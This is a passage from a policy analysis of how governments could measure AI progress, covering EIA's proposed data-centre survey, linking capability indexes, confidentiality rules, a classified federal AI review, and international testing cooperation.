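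EIA used the emergency route for its survey of cryptocurrency miners. According to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*, the agency halted the survey after two industry plaintiffs sued, claiming it was rushed and invasive. The emergency route saved a few months of procedure, but the halt left EIA with no data series. Its next attempt to survey large computing sites began two years later.

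The agency is better prepared for coal shortages. It keeps standby forms, with the questions, the type of company that has to answer and the legal basis already settled, and sends them out only if supplies fail. An AI statistics office could similarly prepare a short form for developers to report how many AI agents they are running and on how many chips, take comments on it in a quiet year, and use it after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. Companies could still sue, but they would find it harder to argue that the office had written the questions in a hurry.

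### Voluntary pilots

On 25 March 2026 EIA launched three pilot surveys of data centres. It used web forms in Texas and Washington state and in-person interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. The agency identified 196 companies operating data centres in these areas and asked each to report on at least one site.

EIA ran the pilots to learn which questions companies can answer accurately. A company with ten sites could report on one and leave out the other nine, so the pilots could not have produced a regional total. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) listed topics including annual electricity consumption, power generated on site, floor area, year of construction, type of data centre, and details of the servers. The agency also asked for power usage effectiveness, the overhead factor that analysts need to convert a site's power into a number of chips. To limit the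 work involved, EIA sent each site only some of the questions.

An analyst who now assumes an overhead factor of 1.25 would estimate that a 100 MW site holds 50,000 chips of 1.6 kW each. If the operator reported a factor of 1.4, the estimate would fall to about 44,600. Satellite images can't reliably show that difference in overhead, but the operator's engineers probably track the factor already.

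EIA had to make the pilots voluntary because it ran them under a general OMB approval for testing questionnaires, which doesn't allow compulsory questions. Voluntary surveys of data centres have had low response rates. In an earlier EIA pilot, reported in 2021, only nine of the 50 facilities the agency approached responded (Congressional Research Service, 2026). When Texas surveyed companies about their water use, fewer than a third answered.

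A low response rate distorts an estimate most when the companies that don't respond differ from those that do. Suppose a country has 900 small data centres that use 5 MW each and 100 large ones that use 100 MW each, for a total of 14,500 MW. If 270 of the small sites and ten of the large ones respond, their average is 8.4 MW. Multiplying that by 1,000 sites gives about 8,400 MW, which is 42 per cent too low. A statistician who knows how many large sites exist can correct for this by scaling up each group separately, but that won't work if the ten large sites that responded are much less busy than the 90 that didn't.

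EIA planned a second set of pilots in at least three more states and expected to finish both sets by 30 September 2026. As of late November, Voltgrid News had found no published results. The response rate from the first three areas would be especially useful because it would show whether companies' attitudes have changed since the earlier pilot. EIA has said it can use the data in research papers but that the data won't count as official statistics.

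### From a promise to a proposed form

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley asked EIA in March for a mandatory annual survey. On 15 April, Warren's office presented the agency's reply as a success in *Energy Information Administration announces plans for a mandatory data center survey* (2026). The reply was more cautious. In it, EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, called the pilots a necessary step towards "a nationwide mandatory survey" and wrote that the agency "currently" planned to develop one after evaluating the pilots.

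On 27 November, EIA published a notice in the Federal Register proposing a new Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, Form EIA-872. It would cover every American data centre whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 MW, enough for about 625 AI chips at 1.6 kW each. The survey would therefore include many sites below the 50 MW threshold of PJM's registry. EIA's definition of a data centre includes separate buildings and clearly marked-off parts of buildings, together with their cooling and backup power. 商傳媒 reports that it also includes campuses where several buildings share power and cooling.

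EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend a total of 12,200 hours on the annual survey, or about 8.7 hours each. At the agency's rate of $94.94 an hour, the survey would cost respondents about $1.16 million a year in total. The Bureau of Industry and Security had estimated that its abandoned reporting rule would take each AI developer up to 333 hours a year. EIA's survey would take less time because most operators already receive electricity bills and know the size of their buildings.

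It isn't yet clear whether the survey will be compulsory. According to Voltgrid News, the notice doesn't settle the question or list the items on the form. The letter to Warren and the 1974 Act both suggest that EIA will require answers. But the agency describes the new survey as part of its statistics on commercial energy use, and its established survey of commercial buildings has been voluntary for their owners. An operator of a 1 MW site might also argue that it isn't a "major" consumer. Only nine of 50 facilities answered in the earlier pilot, so commenters have good reason to ask for a clear statement before the comment deadline of 26 January 2027.

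EIA intends to run the data centre survey in 2027 and ask about 2026. For its new annual survey of manufacturers, *Agency Information Collection Extension With Changes* (2026) opened a first round of comments on 9 February, and EIA (2026) published a second notice 85 days later, on 5 May. If the data centre survey moves at the same pace, its second notice would appear around 20 February 2027, and OMB could take until late April to decide. A lawsuit or a long argument over the questions would delay the first results until 2028.

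Form EIA-872 would not separate AI from other computing unless EIA added questions about AI. In its pilots, EIA did at least test related questions about types of data centre and servers. EIA would publish only combined figures, under the federal law that protects answers to statistical surveys. By contrast, under the instructions for Form EIA-861, the annual utility report, EIA must give company data to other federal agencies on request.

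### Units and indexes

EIA's tables depend on units that don't change. A kilowatt-hour is the same quantity in 2026 as it was in 1980, and a statistician can add one site's consumption to another's. Training compute is fairly close to this once everyone agrees which operations to count, but capability is not. Two models that each have a time horizon of four hours don't add up to one with a horizon of eight hours, and a model can improve at programming without improving at biology.

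A consumer price index is a better guide here. The Bureau of Labor Statistics can't add a haircut to a litre of milk either, so it tracks the price of a fixed basket of goods and updates the basket from time to time. During an update, it prices the old and new baskets for the same period and joins the two series there. An AI office could join two sets of test tasks in a similar way:

| Model | Horizon on the old tasks | Horizon on the new tasks |
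|---|---|---|
| A | 4 hours | Not tested |
| B | 8 hours | 6 hours |
| C | Too good to measure | 12 hours |

The horizon doubled from A to B on the old tasks, and doubled again from B to C on the new ones. On a joined series, C's horizon is therefore four times A's. Comparing A's four hours on the old tasks directly with C's 12 on the new ones would show only a threefold increase. To join the series, the office has to test at least one model on both sets while the old tasks can still measure it. Testing several is safer, because B might be unusually good at one set.

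Linking works only if the two sets of tasks measure roughly the same skill. If the old tasks were all programming exercises and half of the new ones required judgement, the joined series would hide a change in what was being measured. Price statisticians face a similar problem when a new product replaces an old one, and they disagree about how to solve it. But they publish their rules in advance, which makes it harder to choose a method for the result it gives.

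A price index also needs weights, since a rise in rents matters more to most people than a rise in the price of salt. Statisticians can base those weights on household budgets, but they have no equivalent for weighting cyber skills against translation. An AI office could avoid the choice by publishing a separate index for each skill. Ministers would lose the convenience of a single number, but the employment ministry and the cybersecurity agency need different indexes anyway.

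### A few large respondents

Only a few companies train frontier models, but a small industry can still have a statistical series. When the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its reporting rule in 2024, it expected at most 15 companies to exceed the rule's thresholds. One of EIA's surveys covers roughly 2,400 gas and electric utilities, but others are much smaller. EIA's monthly report on the cost of crude oil has 70 respondents, and a monthly survey of solar-panel shipments had 12 before EIA suspended it.

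An AI office would have so few respondents that it could survey every frontier developer. This would eliminate sampling error, but the remaining errors would matter more. If one developer accounts for 40 per cent of the industry's compute and overstates its own by 20 per cent, the total is 8 per cent too high. The same mistake at one of 1,400 equal-sized data centres would change the total by 0.014 per cent. The office also couldn't estimate a missing answer from similar companies, because a leading developer may have no close equivalent. It would need staff who know each company well enough to question an odd figure, and it would have to take particular care not to publish totals that reveal a single company's answer.

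Surveying only a few developers would not automatically exempt the office from the slow approval process under the Paperwork Reduction Act. The Act applies when an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or organisations, and OMB's rules presume that a survey of all or most of an industry reaches ten, even if the industry has fewer members at the time. If eight developers made up most of the industry, the office would have to overcome that presumption or go through the normal process to survey them.

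EIA's methods are well suited to counting chips, which are spread more widely than the developers. The agency plans to survey all utilities from time to time about households that lose power or gas over unpaid bills. In the years between, it will survey a smaller group, chosen partly by size, and use a model to estimate the rest. An AI office could survey all 1,400 data centres once a year and only the 100 largest every month. Suppose the largest sites had 70 per cent of all chips at the last full count, and their chip count then grew by 10 per cent while the smaller sites didn't grow at all. An office that assumed the same growth everywhere would estimate a 10 per cent increase in the total when the true increase was 7 per cent. The next full count would correct the error.

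EIA has collected cost data before. Its Financial Reporting System covered the major American energy producers and split their financial results by line of business and region. A similar form for AI developers could separate the costs of chips, staff and failed experiments. EIA stopped collecting the energy form in 2015, so a legal mandate doesn't guarantee that a series will last.

### Eighteen-month-old data

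If EIA collects figures for 2026 and publishes them at the end of 2027, readers will get an average that is centred on July 2026 and is already 18 months old. How much this matters depends on how fast the quantity grows:

growth since the data = 2^(age of the data / doubling time)

METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, 18 months brings 4.5 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 23. The table compares the annual survey with a monthly one that an office publishes two months after each month ends, so its data are about 2.5 months old.

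| Quantity | Growth in 18 months | Growth in 2.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every four months | 23-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Doubles every nine months, like Epoch AI's estimate of the number of AI chips | 4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Grows by 25 per cent a year | 1.4-fold | 1.05-fold |

An annual survey is good enough for deciding where to build power lines, which take years to complete, but it is nearly useless for telling a minister what the best model can do now. Even an annual average is hard to interpret for something that doubles every four months, because the quantity grows eightfold within the year.

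Official statistics can be published faster than this. EIA publishes US oil inventories every week, days after the week ends, because traders and governments want the number and the companies have systems for reporting it. A monthly form from 15 developers would be far less work than a weekly one from the oil industry, if the questions were simple and stayed the same.

Official figures can help correct faster estimates even when they arrive late. Suppose Epoch AI estimated that data centres used 100 TWh of electricity for AI in 2026, and a later official survey found 120 TWh. An analyst would have reason to raise Epoch AI's current estimate by a fifth, at least until the next survey. This correction assumes that Epoch AI's method misses the same share of electricity use each year, which analysts could test after two or three official surveys.

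### The Census Bureau's question about AI use

The Census Bureau already publishes frequent statistics on AI use by businesses. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million American businesses, split into groups so that the bureau can publish new results every two weeks. Since September 2023 the bureau has asked businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 3.7 per cent at the start to 5.4 per cent in February 2024.

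The series works partly because an owner can answer the question without consulting an engineer or revealing a secret worth protecting. The sample is also large enough to tolerate many missing answers. If 200,000 businesses receive the survey in a fortnight and only 15 per cent reply, the bureau still has 30,000 answers. For a true share of 5 per cent, the standard error of a simple random sample of that size would be about 0.13 percentage points. But if businesses that use AI are more likely to reply, a larger sample wouldn't remove the bias.

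Until the end of 2025 the bureau asked about using AI to produce goods or services. It then broadened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or accounts. The reported share jumped from roughly 10 to 17 per cent, mostly because of the new wording. The new question is probably closer to what people mean by using AI, but an analyst who joins the two series without an adjustment will overstate how fast adoption grew.

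The survey's headline figure counts businesses, so a florist who writes one advertisement with a chatbot counts as much as a bank that uses AI in every department. The figure helps show how AI spreads through the economy, but it doesn't measure compute or capability. An AI statistics office could leave this survey with the Census Bureau and spend its money on measuring quantities that nobody in government measures.

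### Political pressure

Statutory independence has limits, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics found in 2025. On 1 August it reported that the economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours, President Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, claiming without evidence that the numbers were rigged. The bureau revises its figures routinely, because it publishes a first estimate before all the employers in its survey have answered.

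An AI statistics office would have to make large revisions too. METR cut some of its time horizons by up to 20 per cent when it corrected its method in March 2026, and nobody lost their job over it. But if a government statistician announced that American AI was 20 per cent less capable than last month's figure had suggested, a president who had boasted about the old figure might fire them. The next statistician would then have a reason to delay a correction or choose the method that changed the figure least.

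EIA's administrator is also a presidential appointee. The law lets him publish without anyone's approval, but fear of losing his job could still influence what he publishes. A fixed release calendar helps because outsiders notice if a figure is missing on the promised day. Publishing the method and code helps more. Anyone who suspected interference with a test score could then rerun the calculation, as AISI did with METR's data. They couldn't do that with a survey whose individual answers are secret.

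A government can also weaken an agency without changing its figures. According to press reports, EIA lost more than 100 of its roughly 350 employees in 2025 and didn't release that year's edition of its *International Energy Outlook*. Form EIA-872 shouldn't need a large team once it is running. If checking each of 1,400 forms took three hours, the work would take two or three people a year. But it takes more experience to write good questions, find the operators who should answer and follow up with those who don't, and EIA may have lost the people who know how to do this.

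## Confidential data and what the public can learn from it

EIA plans to publish only combined figures from its survey of data centres, so finding out how much power one site uses will still require outside estimates. EIA promises respondents confidentiality under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), a federal law for statistical agencies, according to Voltgrid News. The EU, California and New York also promise confidentiality to developers that report to them, but under different rules.

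### Who may see the figures

| Rule | Who may see a company's figures | What officials may publish |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | The Commission, national authorities and their experts; foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement | A list of models with systemic risk, but no trade secrets |
| California's SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general, who may pass reports to other parts of government | A yearly summary of incidents, without names |
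| New York's RAISE Act | The new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | A yearly report |
| Freedom of Information Act, Exemption 4 | Any agency that lawfully holds them | Whatever the company doesn't keep confidential |
| CIPSEA | The statistical agency's staff, and researchers it approves | Totals that don't reveal any one company's answer |

Article 78 allows European officials to ask only for data that they strictly need for their work under the Act, and they must delete the data once they no longer need it for that work. This protects companies but makes monitoring harder, because a statistician who later changes a definition can't recalculate earlier figures if the AI Office has deleted the underlying data.

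SB 53 exempts incident reports and developers' summaries of internal risks from California's public-records law, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar exemption. Californian developers may also redact the safety documents they have to publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers therefore at least learn that something was removed, as they did with METR's report on Anthropic.

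Under the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request an agency's records, but Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential business information. The Supreme Court broadened this exemption in 2019, in a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for data on how much each store earned from food stamps. Courts had previously asked whether publication would seriously harm a company's competitive position. Now it is enough that the company customarily keeps the information private and the government has promised to do the same. Most developers' figures for training compute would easily qualify.

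Under CIPSEA, the strictest of these rules, a regulator or prosecutor can't obtain a company's answers without its consent, and an official who deliberately leaks them risks up to five years in prison. Companies therefore have less reason to lie. Approved academics can also work with the individual answers and check the agency's calculations, which no outsider can do with the reports sent to California.

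### When a total reveals one company's figure

A statistical agency can accidentally break its promise of confidentiality by publishing a total for a small group. Suppose five developers report their compute as 60, 34, 3, 2 and 1 units, and the agency publishes the total of 100. The second-largest developer can subtract its own 34 and learn that the other four have 66 in total, so the largest has at most 66. If it also knows that the three smallest have at most 6 units together, it can work out that the largest has between 60 and 66.

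To prevent this, statisticians use disclosure control. One common test looks at how much the smaller respondents contribute, because their unknown figures are all that hides the largest one. Under a 15 per cent rule, the agency withholds the total if:

total − largest − second-largest < 0.15 × largest

Here the left side is 100 − 60 − 34 = 6, and the right side is 0.15 × 60 = 9. Since 6 is less than 9, the agency can't publish the total. It may also have to withhold other figures, because if it published 250 units for all AI companies and 150 for those outside this group, anyone could subtract to recover the 100.

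The agency could still publish something less precise:

| What the agency publishes | What the second-largest developer learns | What the public doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| "Between 80 and 160 units" | The largest has at most 126 | Growth within the range |
| The exact total, 18 months late | The largest had at most 66 at the time | The current total |
| "The total doubled in a year" | Nothing about the level, unless it knows last year's total | The level |

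A range can show a trend if each band is twice as wide as the one before. If compute doubled every nine months, the total would move up a band about every nine months. But the agency would reveal more by publishing the band monthly than yearly, because a move from "80 to 160" to "160 to 320" in a monthly release would show that the total had just passed 160.

Ranges can also be too wide to help. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission's template asks for the amount of text in three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The middle band covers a factor of 10,000, so an analyst who used it with a model's known size to estimate training compute would get an equally wide range.

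Delaying publication works well for quantities that grow quickly. At a nine-month doubling time, a developer that had 60 units 18 months ago may have about 240 now, so a rival would learn little about its current plans from the old figure. But a promise of confidentiality under CIPSEA doesn't expire after 18 months. The agency would have to state the delay when it asked for the data, or get the companies' consent later.

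Publishing only a growth rate keeps the current total secret only if the earlier total is also secret, and the same is true of an index that sets the first year to 100. Suppose Epoch AI had estimated last year's total at 45 to 55 units. If the agency announced that the total had doubled, the second-largest developer could infer a current total of 90 to 110, subtract its own figure, and conclude that its rival had at most 76. Good outside estimates make official figures harder to protect, although they also mean that rivals already know much of what the agency wants to protect.

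The simplest solution may be to survey more companies. If 20 smaller developers with 10 units between them joined the five, the total would be 110 and the smaller respondents would contribute 16. That is more than 9, so the agency could publish the exact total. The total would no longer cover only frontier developers, but they would still account for nearly all of it.

Confidentiality mainly affects figures on compute, spending and staff numbers. It rarely affects capability scores, because an institute can test a released model without asking its developer for private data.

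### Does private reporting replace publication?

State monitoring could leave the public knowing less than before. A developer that reports its compute to an official in confidence can refuse to give journalists and researchers the figures because the government already has them. Donors may also stop funding Epoch AI's estimates once a government office has the real numbers, even if that office publishes none of them.

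Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act may give developers a further reason to publish less. It protects information that a company customarily keeps private, so a developer that publishes its training compute each year would struggle to keep the same figure secret in its government filings. A cautious lawyer might advise the developer to stop publishing it.

The best long-running evidence on what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a team led by Stanford University researchers. It scores companies out of 100 on whether they publish details of their data, compute, models and effects on users. The average was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 41 in December 2025. It rose while Biden's reporting order was in force, and much of the fall came after Trump had revoked the order, which is the opposite of what we would expect in the United States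 if the argument were right.

The comparison is weak, however, because the researchers scored a different group of companies each time and changed their criteria in 2025. The AI Act's documentation duties had also begun four months before the last edition, so private reporting in Europe could have contributed to the fall. Competition probably explains more of the secrecy. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute in March 2023, before any of these reporting duties existed.

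Britain's experience supports part of the worry, since AISI's results went mainly to officials and AI companies for its first two years. When it announced its first Trends Report, AISI said the public needed accessible, data-based information about AI progress, but even then it released only a selection of combined results. The public got these results late, though many of the tests would never have taken place without AISI. We cannot know whether the same developers would have let METR run and publish similar tests.

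The clearest loss of public information came in the United States, where CAISI, the government's testing centre, had published assessments of named models and then reportedly received an order to stop. A law requiring CAISI to publish on fixed dates would have helped, but a rule making developers publish more would not, because the government was withholding its own results.

Researchers could test the claim about developers more directly by comparing companies that must report compute privately under a new law with similar companies the law doesn't cover. If the first group went from publishing six compute details each to three, while the second group still published six, private reporting would probably be the cause. The Transparency Index would need to score the same companies on the same criteria before and after the law.

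### The unpublished review under Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump's order of 2 June 2026, requires agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber skills. The results could be the most useful official measurements of AI capability in the United States, and among the least visible. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers that offer a covered model for a review of up to 30 days can also help the government choose the trusted partners who get it next. The order rules out any mandatory licence.

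If the NSA runs the same benchmark on every leading model, it will have a time series that no outside group can match, including scores for models that the public can't yet use. The order lets agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not require them to publish anything.

The administration finished the framework for these reviews around 1 August but didn't publish it. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the White House had previewed it to a select group of technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers.

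The nonprofit Protect Democracy had requested the framework under FOIA on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the order classifies only the benchmarking, and that a document the government has shown to private companies appears unclassified.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), they include a seven-page document of 31 July titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld this document under exemptions for classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and internal government deliberations. It therefore claims that at least part of the framework is classified, contrary to what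 Protect Democracy had assumed. The exemption for internal deliberations is harder to justify if companies saw the same document, though they may have seen a different version.

Conservatives as well as political opponents of Trump have gone to court over secrecy of this kind. The foundation of Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, sued for records on why Biden had used emergency powers to regulate AI, according to the group's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024).

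### Reasons for secrecy and the critics' demands

Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* links the order to Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. According to TechRadar, the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation legitimately need to be secret.

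There are good reasons to keep the tests and some results secret. Developers could train on published tasks. Some cyber tests may rely on software flaws that nobody has repaired, and publishing those tests would help attackers. Announcing that an unreleased model is unusually good at hacking could encourage spies to steal it. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the rules of the review, such as how long it may last or how a developer can appeal.

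Most critics accept that distinction. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security. They also warned that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller developers.

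The most detailed demands come from De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, who considers a security review reasonable in principle. She wants the government to:

- describe publicly which capabilities trigger a review
- set a maximum length for reviews, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power
- publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners
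- give developers written reasons and a right of appeal
- publish yearly figures on the number of models reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended

De Mooy points out that export-control rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The comparison is imperfect because finding out how well a model hacks requires testing it, whereas anyone can count the bits in a key. A public description of the threshold would tell developers roughly what to expect, but would probably leave some cases unclear.

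Her yearly figures would be easy to produce and would reveal few technical secrets. Small numbers could still identify companies. If the NSA reported one restricted model in a quarter when only one developer had released anything, readers would know which developer it was. A yearly count would make this less likely.

The number of covered models could also be a rough measure of progress, as long as the threshold stayed the same. If the count rose from two to nine in a year, the public would learn that the skills the NSA worries about were spreading. But if the NSA had secretly raised the threshold halfway through the year, the count might have stayed at two. The government could publish the date of each change without revealing the threshold.

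Other critics doubt that the review is voluntary. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, according to Protect Democracy. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, and the bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI meanwhile limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that other developers will see Anthropic's treatment as a threat. It recommends that Congress require disclosure and access to the courts whenever a government restricts a model.

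The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that nobody outside government can tell whether officials are acting on a test result or favouring a company. Publishing the rules would not always settle that, but it would give Congress and the courts a standard to compare decisions with.

In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unanswered which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to some American models, and its published trends would then depend on testing those models after release.

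### Site-level figures for European data centres

The EU already collects the kind of data that EIA hopes to get from its new survey. Since 2024, operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment have had to report every year to a European database. At 1.6 kW per installed chip, that threshold is about 310 AI chips. Operators report their floor area, installed power, electricity and water use, and how much of their waste heat is used elsewhere. The Commission publishes totals for the EU and its member states, but not figures for individual sites.

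The dispute over confidentiality comes from a conflict between two EU rules. The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires member states to make operators publish information about each data centre, except for trade secrets and other confidential information. The Commission's 2024 regulation then required officials to treat all site-level information in the database as confidential.

Operators argue that a competitor could use a site's figures to work out its capacity and how busy it is. The concern is reasonable, since an analyst can estimate the number of chips from a site's megawatts. Critics reply that the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty, gives the public a right to environmental information, and that people who live near a data centre need to know how much water and power it uses. A town can't tell from an EU total whether its reservoir can supply another site.

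Secrecy also makes it harder to see which data centres haven't reported. Only about a third of those eligible reported in the first round. If the Commission named the sites in its database, local journalists and researchers could point out the missing ones, as they already do with planning permits.

Even a national total can reveal roughly how much power a single site uses. Suppose a small country has three data centres, which use 40, 5 and 1 MW. The owner of the 5 MW site can subtract its own use from the total of 46 MW and work out that the largest site uses at most 41 MW. Under the 15 per cent rule, officials would have to withhold the national total, because the third site's 1 MW is less than 15 per cent of the largest site's 40 MW, which is 6 MW.

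Governments already publish detailed figures for other large energy sites. The EIA, for example, reports how much electricity individual American power stations generate and how much fuel they burn, even though the stations' owners compete. A similar rule for data centres could make each site's installed power and yearly water use public but keep its monthly electricity use confidential. Building permits and satellite images often reveal a site's approximate capacity already, but a rival could use monthly readings to tell when a new set of chips started running.

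## Shared monitoring for states without their own capacity

The EU can demand documents from OpenAI because the company wants European customers. Kenya hosts no frontier developer, and if it passed a law like the AI Act, a developer could stop selling there and lose very little revenue. Most governments are in Kenya's position. They still have to plan for changes in office work and protect their banks from cyberattacks, so they need to know how fast AI is improving. Much of what they can learn depends on what other governments share.

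Governments can share expert assessments of published evidence, the methods and results of tests, or raw data such as chip counts and training logs. A ministry without technical staff can use an assessment, but a test method helps only a country with people who can run it. With raw data, officials could check an assessment instead of having to trust it. Governments share many assessments, a few tests and almost no raw data on frontier AI.

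### Assessments of published evidence

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and UK AISI coordinated the interim edition of May 2024. About 100 experts, advised by a panel from some 30 countries, wrote each of the full editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026. The British government pays for the secretariat. According to press reports, the United States backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one.

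The International AI Safety Report draws heavily on Epoch AI and METR for trends in compute and task length, and its experts run no tests of their own, so a government that reads it still relies on those groups' data. But the government also gets the judgement of specialists who have compared conflicting studies, which few small countries could pay for themselves. The report goes out of date quickly, since time horizons that double every four months grow eightfold in a year. Bengio's team published two shorter updates in late 2025 to keep it more current.

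In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, its 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and their terms run until February 2029. They serve in a personal capacity, and UN staff support the panel. The United States requested a recorded vote on the appointments and then voted against them, according to *UN Launches Global AI Panel with 40 Experts*.

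The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026 and plans to update it during the year and add briefs on single topics. Kenya has a vote in the assembly that appoints the panel, whereas Britain runs the secretariat of the safety report. But the panel also works from existing research, and the United Nations lists Bengio, who chairs the safety report, as one of the panel's first two co-chairs, alongside the journalist Maria Ressa. If the panel and the safety report describe the same trend, their agreement is therefore only weak confirmation of it.

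### Joint tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together testing bodies from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and renamed it a year later. Each government pays its own staff. Britain is the coordinator for 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

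The network has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the November 2024 pilot, which tested Meta's Llama 3.1. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* explains that the institutes used two software platforms and examined how differences in method affected the results.

In February 2025 members tested whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which used 699 English prompts translated, in full or in part, into nine other languages. Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in all ten languages, and people from the institutes judged the answers. The safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but both models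 stayed within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of their English results. Safeguards against jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules, were the weakest. Most languages had only a few annotators, so some of the small differences may reflect who judged the answers.

The third test, published in July 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 158 fraud and leak tasks, most of them adapted from public benchmarks. Kenya wrote ten new ones on scams such as phishing. The agents used simulated tools, so no real money moved if an agent agreed to pay a fraudster.

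These tests don't amount to monitoring. The members changed the models and tasks each time, and in the last two tests they didn't say which model got which score, because they mainly wanted to improve their methods. They could turn the language test into a series by running the same prompts on a new open-weight model every year. They would have to add some private prompts, since the originals are on a public website.

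The network's first guidance document may do more for monitoring than the joint tests. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members completed the guidance around the time of their meeting in Seoul. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, and draw out a model's full ability. Two countries can combine their results only if they agree on settings such as how many tokens a model may use.

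A country can take part in joint tests for years without learning to run one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member did in all three joint tests and found no later tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya progressed from judging answers in Kiswahili to writing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. There is no record of Canada running one either, so national wealth doesn't fully explain which members ran models. In the agent test, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to spot mistakes in Kiswahili, but they had little control over the scoring system.

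### Agreements between two countries

On 25 May 2026 Britain and Australia signed a memorandum on cooperation between AISI and Australia's new institute. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says they will share information on frontier capabilities, do joint research and possibly exchange staff. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists similar aims and does not mention access to unreleased models.

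Australia's March 2026 memorandum with Canada creates no legal obligations, provides no money and doesn't authorise either side to share classified or sensitive information (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada*, 2026).

Britain's agreement with the United States in April 2024 provided for shared access to models, and late that year the two countries' institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The United States had the developers and Britain had experienced testers, so each had something to offer the other, whereas Kenya has less to offer.

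### Official figures from the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, comes closest to pooling official data on AI. National statistical offices ask companies whether they use AI, and the OECD combines the answers. The share of companies using AI rose from about 14 per cent in 2024 to 20 per cent in 2025. Most of the OECD's other AI figures reuse private data. Its investment series, for example, comes from a commercial database, and its incident monitor relies on news reports.

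In 2025 the OECD also published indicators that rate AI on nine human abilities, including language, vision and handling objects, on a scale from one to five. Experts choose the level after reviewing published evidence. The indicators cover skills that AISI doesn't test, but a single level can span years of progress, so a ministry couldn't use them to see whether progress had sped up in the past year. The OECD doesn't collect data on training compute or costs from developers.

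| Arrangement | Who pays for it and staffs it | Where its data come from |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | British-funded secretariat, outside experts | Published research |
| UN panel | UN staff, 40 members in a personal capacity | Published research |
| Network of institutes | Each member government | Its own tests, at irregular intervals |
| Bilateral agreements | Usually each side pays its own costs | Some joint tests |
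| OECD indicators | OECD members and their statistical offices | Official surveys, private databases, news and expert ratings |

### How oil importers pool their data

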